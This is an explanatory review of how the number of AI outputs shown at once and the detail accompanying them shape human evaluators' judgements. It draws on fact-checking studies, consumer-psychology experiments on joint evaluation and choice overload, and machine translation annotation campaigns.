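# How the number and detail of AI outputs shown affects human evaluators' judgements

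## What evaluators are shown and how their judgements are measured

In human evaluation, people judge an AI system's outputs, for example by deciding whether an answer is true or rating a translation's quality from 0 to 100. Developers use these judgements to compare systems, train new ones and monitor those already in use. The people who judge are called evaluators (many papers write "rater" or "annotator"). Whoever designs the evaluation chooses beforehand the number of outputs to show and the detail to include. The number shown, written k, is how many outputs for the same input appear together. The detail is the information that comes with or inside each output, such as sources, reasoning, a verdict, a confidence figure or the surrounding conversation. Either choice can change the judgements, even when the outputs stay the same.

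Suppose a chatbot's answer about the Sydney Harbour Bridge includes the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932," and an evaluator has to decide whether that sentence is accurate. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave online participants this kind of task, using 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini models had given to users. In the simplest version, the evaluator reads one answer, searches the web and decides. There are several ways the designer could show the evaluator more.

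### Three kinds of "more"

The designer could show two competitors' answers beside the original, which would raise k, the number of outputs shown, from one to three and let the evaluator compare them. Researchers call a judgement of one output alone pointwise, a judgement of two against each other pairwise, and a judgement of k together k-wise. If a competitor's answer gives 1923 as the opening year, the evaluator will probably examine the date more closely and may change their verdict on the original sentence. A change in verdict caused by the other outputs shown is a context effect.

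The designer could instead put the question to the same chatbot three times and show all three answers. Here k is still three, but the evaluator learns how much one system varies between attempts, not how it compares with other systems. The answers are also more alike. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, collected at least 30 responses to each of 279 open-ended prompts from each of 18 language models. Two responses by the same model differed in length by 486 characters on average, and two responses by different models by 1,511. On an embedding measure, which compares texts by a numerical summary of their meaning, the average distance was 0.101 within a model and 0.176 between models, against 0.895 for responses paired at random across prompts. So answers from three systems differ visibly in length and layout but have fairly similar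 content, while three answers from one system are similar in both respects, and a result from one design may not hold for the other.

The designer could also leave k at one and add detail about the single answer. Jain and colleagues built an AI assistant that could display web search results, quotations chosen as evidence, claim-by-claim reasoning, a verdict on the sentence and a confidence score, and they switched these parts on and off.

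The number of outputs shown at once, k, is separate from the total number judged. Someone who checks 200 answers one at a time has k = 1 throughout, but by the end has had a lot of practice and may be tired. Practice can have a large effect. Unaided participants in Jain and colleagues' study were right 75.1% of the time in the first wave and 82.7% in a later wave, which drew on the same pool of people after they had had more practice. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) tracked such change directly by having people label the same texts before and after their main work. If an experiment ran k = 1 in the morning and k = 3 in the afternoon, its results could not separate the effect of k from the effects of practice and tiredness.

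When the total number of outputs is fixed, changing k, the number shown side by side, also changes the number of screens. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked errors in translations and scored each translation, seeing one to four at a time. Each document had twelve translations in total, so it took twelve screens at k = 1, six at k = 2, four at k = 3 and three at k = 4.

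### Measures of a judgement

Accuracy is the share of judgements that match the gold label, the answer that the experimenters treat as correct. Consistency is the extent to which evaluators agree with their own earlier judgements of the same output, or with each other. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) reports that the content analyst Klaus Krippendorff called the first kind of agreement stability and the second reproducibility, and distinguished both from accuracy.

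For verdicts such as right and wrong, the simplest measure of consistency is percentage agreement, the number of items with matching labels divided by the number of items. It flatters evaluators who favour one label. Two people who each call 90% of answers right, at random, will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives it as

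κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each person uses each label. The two random evaluators get a kappa of zero, and perfect agreement gives one.

For numerical scores the mean absolute difference is easier to read. If aᵢ and bᵢ are two scores for output i, and there are n outputs, then

mean absolute difference = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

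Zouhar and colleagues measure both forms of consistency with mean absolute error, the average size of the difference between paired scores. If one evaluator gives three outputs scores of 80, 60 and 40 and another gives them 70, 65 and 40, the scores differ by 10, 5 and 0 points, so the mean absolute error is 5. Some papers instead report a correlation, which doesn't capture a constant difference between evaluators. If one evaluator scores every output exactly 20 points below another, their scores correlate perfectly but have a mean absolute error of 20.

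Often nobody cares about single scores, because the purpose is to rank systems. Ranking stability is how far a ranking made from part of the data matches the ranking made from all of it, and the usual yardstick is Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of systems, count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (D), and compute

τ = (C − D) / (m(m − 1)/2)

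where m is the number of systems. Four systems make six pairs. If two neighbours swap places, five pairs keep their order and one reverses, and tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings −1. A variant, tau-b, adjusts the denominator for ties. Zouhar and colleagues compute tau-b between the full ranking and rankings from random subsets of 10% to 90% of the data, and average over 100 runs. A high value means that a smaller and cheaper evaluation would have led to much the same ranking. It is no evidence that the ranking is right, since a bias that runs through all the data will also run through every subset.

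Calibration concerns confidence. A well-calibrated evaluator who claims to be 70% sure is right on about 70% of those occasions. The crude check subtracts accuracy from average stated confidence. The Brier score works judgement by judgement:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated probability that judgement i is correct, and oᵢ is 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 however many judgements are correct. The score combines calibration with the ability to tell sure cases from doubtful ones, which is a reason to report the crude gap too.

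### How consistency can rise while accuracy falls

These measures can move in opposite directions. In a hypothetical example, two evaluators judge whether the same 10 chatbot answers are right or wrong. Each is correct on 7, they agree on 6, and both state 70% confidence. They then see an AI system's verdict beside each answer. The verdicts are wrong on 4 of the 10, but both evaluators follow every one, now with 90% confidence. Each is now correct on only 6, while they agree on all 10.

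| Measure | Without the AI verdict | With the AI verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the evaluators | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Accuracy of each evaluator | 70% | 60% |
| Stated confidence | 70% | 90% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 0 points | 30 points |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.33 |

Agreement improves greatly, even after correcting for chance. If each evaluator had at first called five answers right and five wrong, kappa would rise from 0.2 to 1. But the Brier score worsens from (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49)/10 = 0.21 to (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81)/10 = 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% would score. The supervisor also loses a way to find mistakes. At first, the evaluators disagreed on four of the five answers that at least one of them had misjudged, so a supervisor knew where to look. Afterwards, they misjudge four answers and disagree on none, and a third evaluator who also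 followed the verdict would not add any disagreement.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked crowdworkers to label the themes in excerpts from community conversations, with five people labelling each excerpt. When workers had no help, only 8% of the labels that the language model GPT-4 would have suggested were applied by all five. When the interface highlighted those suggestions in advance, this rose to 38%, and workers reported more confidence in their answers. Agreement and confidence also rose in the invented example. It is unknown whether accuracy fell in the study, because the task was subjective and had no independent gold label.

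James distinguishes reliability from validity, since evaluators can apply a scheme consistently and still fail to measure what it was meant to measure. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), each automated rater scored related symptoms consistently, with a median of 0.91 on Cronbach's alpha, an index of internal consistency. Across raters, however, internal consistency had a correlation of only 0.02 with how well they identified depression. Agreement across rewordings of the prompt did correlate with validity, at 0.71. Some consistency checks are therefore informative, but researchers can't tell which ones without an outside standard.

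### What the experimental designs can establish

Evaluators' accuracy is measured against gold labels. Jain and colleagues took theirs from human raters they considered high in quality, so "accuracy" in their study means agreement with those raters. Participants could also answer "Can't confidently assess", which the researchers counted as an error, so a display that made people more cautious could appear to make them less accurate.

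The most serious problem arises when the AI information under study influences the gold labels. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels against the majority view of unassisted workers and got an average F1 of 0.47 (F1 combines the share of applied labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that were applied, and 1 is perfect). The same labels scored 0.79 against the majority view of workers who had read GPT-4's suggestions.

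An experimenter can compare two displays by showing them to different people or to the same people. Using different people is called a between-subjects design. Jain and colleagues divided participants into ten separate groups averaging 72 people each, one working unaided and nine with different assistance. Nobody could carry over a habit from one display to another, so differences between the group averages can be attributed to the displays as long as the groups were alike to begin with. However, differences between people add noise, which only larger groups will reduce. The design also cannot show how any particular person would have judged under another display.

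In a within-subject design, each person works under every condition and serves as their own comparison. In *See2Refine* (2026), a study of AI-designed signals for external displays on vehicles, participants rated the work of five models and hardly agreed on absolute scores. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items, was 0.131 for one type of display and 0.087 for the other. Comparisons within each person can still be valid, because a harsh rater is harsh to all five models. However, such data cannot support a claim that another panel would give a model the same absolute score.

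The weakness of this design is carry-over, because people learn, get tired or notice what the experiment is about. Zouhar and colleagues randomised the order of their conditions and never showed a translator the same document at two values of k. Randomising evens out the effects of practice on average, but seeing four translations together may still change how someone later judges one alone.

Neither arrangement measures how consistent a person is with themselves. To measure that, experimenters include hidden duplicates, which are outputs shown a second time without notice. Zouhar and colleagues added two duplicated translations to the ten real ones in their main experiment. Duplicates help separate consistent evaluators from inconsistent ones, but someone who remembers the earlier answer will look more consistent than they are, while someone who has learned in between will look less consistent.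 The result also applies only to that evaluator. The sole annotator behind *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a project on the grammar of medieval Latin documents, gave recurring phrases the same part-of-speech labels 99.30% of the time. The paper notes that a second annotator might have applied the scheme differently and that consistency is easiest to achieve on formulaic repeats.

A small number of repeated comparisons also can't distinguish a rater who is guessing from one with real but inconsistent judgement. *PriorProof* (2026), a study of novelty in mathematical proofs, showed raters twelve two-way choices three times each. One rater, whose answers the study eventually excluded, matched their own majority choice on 28 of 36 presentations. Random answers would match on 27 on average, because at least two of any three answers to a two-way choice must agree. The rater answered four of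 the twelve choices the same way all three times, and random answers would do at least that well 35% of the time. This rater first drew attention by taking a median of about seven seconds on material meant to take 90 to 120.

Staged disclosure measures how added detail affects a single judgement. The evaluator records a verdict, sees the extra information, and then keeps or revises the verdict. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), an annotation project on what a text reveals about its speaker, used this order and showed a model's output only after the annotator had decided, so that the first judgement stayed independent. In the invented example, each evaluator's correct answers fell from seven to six. That drop could come from one changed verdict, or from seven, with four correct answers abandoned and three mistakes corrected. Only a record of both verdicts on each item can separate over-reliance, which is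 following AI information when it is wrong, from the useful corrections that partly offset it.

In a staged experiment, committing to an answer first may change how people treat the AI's advice. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which deciding before seeing the advice reduced over-reliance. The staged design may therefore understate the harm of a wrong verdict shown from the start. It also gives everyone a second look, which can help by itself, so the comparison needs another group that reconsiders its answers with nothing new to read.

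## Psychology experiments on more options and more information

Psychologists have long studied whether people judge an option differently when they see it next to an alternative, and whether more information leads to better judgements. Their participants priced stereos, sampled jam, assessed a patient and predicted football results. Many of these tasks have no right answer, so the researchers often measured preference or satisfaction where an AI evaluation would measure accuracy. The explanations for the results apply to AI evaluation better than the numerical results do, because they can help predict how people will judge AI outputs.

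### Options judged alone and side by side

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 202 students in Chicago how much they would pay for a CD changer, a player that holds several discs. One model held 5 discs and had a total harmonic distortion of 0.003%. The other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. Every student read that distortion measures sound quality and that lower is better. Some priced both models side by side, which Hsee calls joint evaluation. Others saw only one model, which he calls separate evaluation. These arrangements correspond to pairwise and pointwise judgement. Some students in each arrangement also learned that distortion on the market runs from 0.002% at best to 0.012% at worst. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, a review of such experiments, report the average prices:

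| What students knew about distortion | Models seen | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower is better | Both | $228 | $204 |
| Lower is better | One | $212 | $256 |
| Lower is better, plus the market range | Both | $222 | $186 |
| Lower is better, plus the market range | One | $222 | $177 |

Without the market range, students who saw only one model offered $44 more for the 20-disc player than for the player with better sound, while students who saw both offered $24 more for the one with better sound. Hsee explains this preference reversal with the evaluability hypothesis, the idea that an attribute that is hard to judge alone has little influence when people see the options separately and more when they see them together. Most students have some idea whether 20 discs is a lot, but a distortion of 0.01% means little to them until they see 0.003% beside it.

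Hsee also asked the students who saw one model to rate how well they could judge each figure, on a scale from 1 to 4. They averaged 1.98 for distortion and 3.25 for disc capacity. Learning the market range raised the rating for distortion to 2.53, and the reversal disappeared. That is good evidence for the explanation, because the effect went away when Hsee changed its supposed cause. The side-by-side result is weaker by itself, since the $24 difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Students who saw both models also had to say which deserved the higher price before naming any figures, so the number of models wasn't the only difference between the groups. But they did this with and without the market range, so the extra step can't easily explain why the range mattered.

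Added detail can create a reversal as well as remove one. In another of Hsee's experiments, 98 students priced two televisions with ratings for picture clarity (90 and 40) and warranty (9 and 18). When both ratings were unexplained numbers, there was no reversal, and the students who compared the two sets offered more for the clearer picture. They then learned that the warranty rating was a length in months. This made warranty easy to judge alone, while clarity remained hard to judge, and a reversal appeared. Offers were higher for the clearer set when the two were judged side by side, but higher for the set with the longer warranty when each was judged alone.

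Hsee and colleagues showed more directly how a reference point changes a pointwise rating. They asked 294 students to rate a foreign applicant's potential to succeed in college from 0 to 10, based on one score from an unfamiliar exam. Students who knew nothing about the distribution of scores gave an average of 5.1 to an applicant with 1,100 points and 5.8 to one with 1,400, a difference that could easily be chance. Students who knew that the average score was 1,250 mainly distinguished scores below it from scores above it, giving average ratings of 4.6 and 4.7 to 1,100 and 1,200, and 6.4 and 6.8 to 1,300 and 1,400. Students who knew the best and worst scores distinguished all four, with average ratings of 3.0, 4.0, 6.5 and 8.3. Someone who rates the depth of a single chatbot answer without knowing how deep such answers usually are is in much the same position as the students who knew nothing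 about the distribution.

Seeing options side by side improves a judgement only if it gives more weight to an attribute that should count. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw one dinnerware set at a time valued a set of 24 intact pieces above a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. When people saw both sets, the preference reversed. The larger set is the better deal, since the owner can throw away the broken pieces. But an answer with 31 correct claims and a few false ones may not be better than one with 24 correct claims, because the reader may not know which claims to ignore.

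Other researchers have tested the hypothesis on gambles. Preference reversals with gambles usually appear when people choose one gamble but put a higher price on another. In *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, participants who evaluated gambles separately favoured the more variable ones whether they chose or set a price. So how people saw the gambles affected their preferences even when the form of the response did not.

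The line between joint and separate evaluation is also less sharp than these experiments suggest. Hsee and colleagues treat it as a continuum, because someone who sees options one after another can remember the earlier ones and compare. The students in the CD changer experiment priced only one machine each, but an evaluator who scores 200 answers one at a time soon forms a range of good and bad answers to compare new ones against. Where that range starts will depend on which answers came first.

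### Decoys

Adding an option that almost nobody chooses can change how people choose between the others. Suppose answer A would score 9 for accuracy and 5 for clarity, and answer B would score 6 and 9. Some evaluators will prefer A and some B. A third answer, C, would score 8 for accuracy and 4 for clarity. C is more accurate than B but worse than A on both counts, so almost nobody should choose it. Adding it can still increase the share of people who choose A, because A is clearly better than C and B is not. This is the decoy effect, or attraction effect, which Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto demonstrated with consumer choices in 1982. It violates regularity, an axiom of classical choice theory under which adding an option cannot make an existing option more popular.

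A third option can also change the difference between joint and separate evaluation. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) added a third option to pairs that normally produce a reversal, and the reversal changed in the first two of its three studies. A result from comparing two answers may therefore not hold for three.

Decoy effects don't appear consistently outside neat laboratory displays. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in 2014 that the effect appeared when researchers described products with numbers, but mostly failed to appear when participants saw pictures or experienced the attributes for themselves. AI answers don't come with numerical ratings for qualities such as accuracy, so readers have to notice for themselves that C is worse than A in every respect, and many won't when the answers are long. The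 later comparison of scores and choices considers whether decoys affect judgements of online information.

### Choice overload

Choice overload is the idea that too many options can make people less likely to choose, or less happy with what they choose. The best-known evidence comes from Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000), who set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store. Of the shoppers who stopped, 30% bought a jam when the table held 6 jams, but only 3% did when it held 24. In another experiment, people who picked a chocolate from 30 rated it 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for people who picked from 6.

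Later attempts to repeat these results failed. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) describes a jam study with 504 shoppers in a German supermarket that found no overload, and unsuccessful repeats with chocolates and jelly beans. The paper then combines 63 results from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. It measures each result with Cohen's d, the difference between the large-set and small-set groups divided by the pooled standard deviation, where positive values indicate overload. On average, a larger set made almost no difference (d = 0.02, 95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12).

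By contrast, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 results with 7,202 participants and found a significant overall effect of choice overload once they took four conditions into account. Overload was more likely when the task was difficult, the set of options was complex, people were unsure what they wanted, or they aimed to keep effort low.

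The two analyses conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In data that Scheibehenne and colleagues compiled, one of Chernev's own chocolate experiments gave an effect of −0.36 for people with an ideal chocolate in mind and 0.72 for people without one. The first group did better with more options and the second did worse, but the simple average is only 0.18. Scheibehenne and colleagues also found that people with expertise or clear prior preferences gained from larger sets. Both teams therefore accept that the effect varies with the person, but they disagree about whether a general effect remains after allowing for that variation. The answer depends partly on which conditions the original experimenters studied.

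There are reasons for caution about both analyses. Scheibehenne and colleagues found that journal articles reported effects about 0.27 higher than unpublished work, and that later experiments tended to find less overload. An analysis that relies on published work will probably exaggerate the effect. Chernev and colleagues had to classify experiments whose results were already known, which makes it easier to find conditions that fit the results.

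Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, offer a mathematical explanation for why experiments on choice overload disagree. Suppose satisfaction rises with the number of options and then falls, with a peak at 10 options for newcomers and 30 for experts. An experiment comparing 6 options with 24 will then find that experts are more satisfied with the larger set, and may find that newcomers are less satisfied. Most experiments compared only two set sizes, so they could not reveal the curve. Zhang and Xu show that a curve whose peak varies would produce the observed pattern of conflicting results, and they conclude that overload is real. They infer this from the pattern across experiments, and an experiment that tested many set sizes on the same kind of people would be more convincing.

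The most useful results for evaluators concern number and detail together. Greifeneder, Scheibehenne and Kleber (2010) varied both. Scheibehenne and colleagues report that increasing a set of pencils from 6 to 30 had an effect of −0.12 when the pencils differed on one attribute and 0.81 when they differed on six. For MP3 players, the effect was −0.28 with four attributes and 0.54 with nine. These results suggest that the burden comes from the number of options multiplied by the amount to consider about each.

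But the option sets in this literature are much larger than those in AI evaluation. The small sets averaged seven options and the large ones 34. An evaluator who compares two to four answers sees fewer options than participants saw in the small condition of most of these experiments.

### More information about one case

The classic experiment on the effect of more information is Stuart Oskamp's *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965). The 32 judges were eight clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and six undergraduates. They read about one real man in four stages, starting with a brief sketch and getting more information at each stage. After each stage they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his personality and behaviour, with five options each, and stated how confident they were.

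| Material read so far | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief sketch | 26.0% | 33.2% | 7.2 points |
| Plus childhood | 23.0% | 39.2% | 16.2 points |
| Plus school and college | 28.4% | 46.0% | 17.6 points |
| Plus army service and later life | 27.8% | 52.8% | 25.0 points |

The judges' accuracy hardly changed, but their confidence rose at every stage, so their calibration steadily worsened. By the end, they expected to be right about half the time but were right little more than a quarter of the time. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

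The design of Oskamp's study limits how far its results generalise. It used only one case, and perhaps this man's life story had little bearing on the 25 questions. The judges also answered the same questions four times, so some of the increase in confidence could come from repetition. Oskamp had no comparison group that answered again without reading anything new.

Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, found in three studies that when judges received more information, their confidence increased more than their accuracy. According to The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011), the judges in one of the studies were college football experts who predicted the outcomes of games. That study adds to Oskamp's result because it involved many events with known outcomes and people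 who knew the subject. Accuracy can improve while calibration gets worse, if confidence rises faster, so the common retelling that "more information doesn't help" is too strong.

Extra information sometimes reduces accuracy. In an experiment with real bets, reported in *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), sports fans earned less when they knew the teams' names, but still believed that the names helped them. The fans probably had opinions about the teams they recognised and gave those opinions too much weight relative to better evidence.

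### Why confidence outruns accuracy

Part of the explanation is that pieces of information overlap. Suppose two cues each have a correlation r with the outcome and a correlation ρ with each other. The share of variation in the outcome that the best linear combination of them can explain is

R² = 2r² / (1 + ρ)

If r is 0.4, one cue explains 16% of the variance. Adding a second cue that is unrelated to the first (ρ = 0) doubles this to 32%. But if the cues are correlated at 0.8, together they explain only 17.8%. A person who treats the second cue as independent confirmation will feel much better informed, even though it adds little information. Someone checking a chatbot's claim would be misled in this way by three web pages that copy the same press release.

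Even when new cues are independent, people have trouble combining them. They can keep only a few considerations in mind, and may weigh the same cue differently from one case to the next. Ruscio (2000), in *The Role of Complex Thought in Clinical Prediction*, notes that clinicians' predictions are generally less accurate than statistical ones, and that clinicians are unreasonably confident in their own. A formula applies the same weights every time, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in combining information, and that more information won't necessarily help. Among Ruscio's 112 participants, need for cognition, the inclination to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking, was associated with consistency, accuracy and how they weighted cues.

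Tsai and colleagues suggest that judges fail to allow for the cognitive limits that prevent them from using additional information well, so their confidence rises with the amount they receive. The extra material would do less harm if judges discounted it. The same worry applies to people who research a claim online. Experiments covered later examine their confidence.

Information is more likely to help when it is relevant, new to the person and easy to combine with the other information they have. The market range in the CD changer experiment had all these properties, as it was a single sentence that helped the students interpret a number they already had. The exam-score experiment is similar, although it showed that students could tell scores apart, not that their ratings predicted success in college.

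### Predictions for evaluators

If the evaluability hypothesis applies to AI outputs, evaluators who see one answer will rely on what they can judge without a comparison, such as spelling, tone and obvious errors. Completeness is much harder to judge alone, because a reader who doesn't know the subject can't see what an answer has left out. A second answer that includes the missing point would reveal the omission, so completeness should count for more in pairwise judgement. Length might also count for more, because it is easy to compare, though it is often irrelevant. Examples of good and bad answers should bring pointwise scores closer to pairwise choices, as the market range did for the CD changers. Pointwise scores should also move closer to pairwise choices during a long session, as evaluators learn how much the answers vary.

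Showing evaluators four answers instead of two is unlikely to cause choice overload by itself. Overload is more likely when the answers are long, the evaluator doesn't know the subject and time is short. A third answer could also change which of the other two the evaluator prefers, especially if it is a visibly worse version of one of them.

Adding detail to a single answer should raise evaluators' confidence fairly reliably, but it should raise their accuracy only when it gives them new information they can use. Showing the name of the system that produced the answer could make evaluators more confident but less accurate, as the team names did with the fans.

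Some of these predictions may well fail for evaluators of AI outputs. Evaluators can misjudge an answer, whereas shoppers and students pricing stereos can't be wrong about what they like. The choice-overload experiments mostly measured satisfaction or whether people chose at all, but an evaluator usually has to give a verdict, whether or not the task is enjoyable. Hsee gave his participants two clearly separate attributes per product, and he says that the hypothesis applies best in such cases. The qualities of a text are harder to separate, and the evaluator has to find them by reading. Four jars of jam can be seen at a glance, but reading time grows with the number of answers, and four 400-word answers add up to 1,600 words.

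One answer can also give evaluators information about another, as with the conflicting dates for the Sydney Harbour Bridge. The consumer experiments, such as the one with jams, have no equivalent.

Fact-checking also differs from clinical cases and football games because a single reliable source can settle the question. Oskamp's judges had to infer a stranger's behaviour from his biography, and more chapters would not have settled most of the questions. The football experts were predicting games whose results no statistic could guarantee. But an evaluator who sees a reliable source for the date a bridge opened may justifiably go from guessing to near certainty. For factual claims, then, experiments on information quantity probably underestimate how much good evidence helps. They are a better guide to tasks where nobody can look up the answer, such as judging whether a long piece of advice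 will turn out well.

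## Annotation experiments that vary the number of outputs on a screen

Most of the direct evidence on the number of outputs shown comes from machine translation. Researchers have compared translation systems in an annual campaign since 2006, now run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), and have more than once changed how many translations a judge sees at a time. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, report that in 2007 WMT moved from five-point scales for fluency and adequacy to rankings of five translations to improve agreement.

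### Ranking five translations at once

*Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) describes a task in which each judge saw a source sentence, a human reference translation and up to five anonymous machine translations in random order. The judge ranked the machine translations from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), with ties allowed. A ranking of five translations gives ten pairwise comparisons. Judges completed 32,499 rankings that year at an average of 104 seconds per ranking, or about ten seconds per pairwise comparison.

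However, ten comparisons from one ranking contain less information than ten separate ones. Once a judge has put A above B and B above C, the order of A and C follows. Five translations can be ranked without ties in 120 orders, so one ranking carries at most log₂ 120, or about 6.9, bits of information, while ten independent two-way choices could carry ten bits.

Agreement was modest from 2012 to 2016, when average kappa ranged from 0.26 to 0.41 between judges and from 0.41 to 0.60 between a judge's own repeated judgements. Nobody ranked the same translations in sets of two or three, so these figures can't show whether five was too many. They also depend on which systems took part. For Czech to English translation, kappa between judges fell from 0.458 in 2015 to 0.244 in 2016, and Bojar and colleagues note that the 2016 field included several systems of very similar quality. Such systems would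 be hard to rank however many were shown together.

A more serious problem was that a system's results depended on which translations happened to appear beside its own. A system often shown beside poor translations won more comparisons than it deserved. The overall ranking also depended on the statistical method used to combine the partial rankings. Lopez (2012) reanalysed the judgements from 25 WMT ranking tasks of 2010 and 2011 and got some orders that were surprisingly different from the published ones.

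The 2016 WMT organisers therefore tried direct assessment alongside the official ranking. Crowdworkers scored one translation at a time on a 100-point scale, so neighbouring translations could not influence the score. According to Song and colleagues, this method needed about 15 judgements per item to be reliable, and as systems improved, it wrongly placed high-quality human translations below machine output. In 2021 WMT introduced a more expensive method in which experts mark individual errors, still in one translation at a time.

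### Relative scores for generated sentences

*RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) compared three ways of judging sentences that computer systems had written from structured data. The first was a six-point scale. The second was magnitude estimation, in which workers compare a sentence with a reference sentence that has a fixed score, and give twice that score to a sentence that seems twice as good. The third was a new method, RankME, which combines magnitude estimation with a relative ranking of all the systems' sentences. Three crowdworkers judged each output, with 100 outputs from each of three systems.

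They also varied whether workers judged naturalness, quality and informativeness in one task or in three separate tasks. The table gives the intraclass correlation between workers, where higher values mean better agreement.

| Criterion | How workers judged it | Six-point scale | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | With the other criteria | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Quality | With the other criteria | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
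| Informativeness | With the other criteria | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Naturalness | Separately | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Quality | Separately | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | Separately | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Comparing plain magnitude estimation with RankME comes closest here to isolating the effect of k, because both use the same kind of scale. When workers judged the criteria separately, RankME improved agreement by 0.15 for naturalness, 0.08 for quality and 0.03 for informativeness. When they judged all three together, RankME reduced agreement on quality from 0.22 to 0.10.

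Separating the criteria had a much larger effect than adding sentences. It raised RankME's agreement from 0.10 to 0.68 on quality and from 0.11 to 0.42 on naturalness. Novikova and colleagues also removed the source data from the naturalness task because it was irrelevant to whether a sentence sounded natural. Showing less detail may therefore have contributed to the increase in that task.

*Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018) reports on a competition that used RankME on a larger scale. Crowdworkers scored five systems' outputs at a time, producing 4,239 five-way rankings for naturalness and 2,979 for quality. Each criterion had a clear winner, but even with five outputs shown together, the rankings did not statistically separate the next 13 systems for naturalness or the next 11 for quality.

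### One to four translations on a screen

The WMT and RankME results don't show what happens when only k changes. Zouhar and colleagues tested this in 2026 with contrastive error span annotation, a method that combines error marking, a score for each translation and a side-by-side display. Professional translators judged English-to-Japanese translations of 97 roughly paragraph-length segments from 38 documents. The documents included news articles, screenshots of social media posts and short narrated videos. Nine machine systems and one professional translator had translated each document.

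The task had four steps:

1. The translator read or watched the source document, with one, two, three or four translations in columns beside it.
2. They highlighted each error in every translation and marked it as minor (awkward phrasing, for example) or major (a change or confusion of the meaning). If a translation left out something important, they highlighted a tag for missing text.
3. They scored each translated segment from 0 to 100 in steps of five, with the help of written descriptions. A score from 45 to 60, for example, meant that the main ideas were there but the text was usable only after substantial revision.
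4. They moved on to another screen with more translations of the same document. They could go back and change earlier answers.

The columns had the same width at every value of k, including when a translation was shown alone. In the results below, both kinds of disagreement are mean absolute differences on the 100-point scale, and ranking stability is an average tau-b.

| Translations per screen | Seconds per segment | Difference between evaluators | Difference within an evaluator | Ranking stability | Errors marked per segment |
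|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 0.802 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 0.786 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 0.813 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 0.797 | 1.6 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend three translations per screen, which gave the shortest time, the smallest difference between evaluators and the highest ranking stability. Of six translators who stated the largest number they could handle at once, three also said three, two said two and one said four.

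### Where the time went

The case for showing more than one translation is strongest on time. Three per screen took 31% less time per segment than one per screen. An obvious reason is that the translator reads the source document once per screen, and with three translations on a screen there are a third as many screens. A simple model of this is

T(k) = a + b/k

where T is the time per translated segment, a is the time spent on the translation itself and b is the time spent on the source. The times for one and two translations give b = 44.8 seconds and a = 33.0 seconds. The model then predicts 47.9 seconds at k = 3 and 44.2 at k = 4. The translators actually took 53.7 and 59.3. At four translations, something else was costing them about 15 seconds per segment, perhaps the effort of comparing so many columns. The model is only rough, since it attributes the whole saving between one and two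 translations to shared reading, and the translators also marked fewer errors at k = 2.

The drop in marked errors matters for the recommendation because it could explain most of the time saved. At k = 1, translators spent about 40 seconds on a segment for each error they marked, so marking 1.5 errors instead of 1.9 would save about 16 of the 24 seconds at the same pace. They may have saved this time by marking fewer false errors, or by missing real ones and so doing less of the job. Zouhar and colleagues illustrate their method with a case in which some errors go undetected when a translation appears alone, but in their main experiment translators marked the most errors in that condition.

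The effect on average time also varied by type of material. Showing three per screen instead of one cut the time from 81.1 seconds to 43.0 for news and from 100.3 to 71.3 for narrated videos. For social media posts, it made almost no difference (55.4 seconds with one and 55.7 with three), and two per screen was fastest, at 39.2 seconds.

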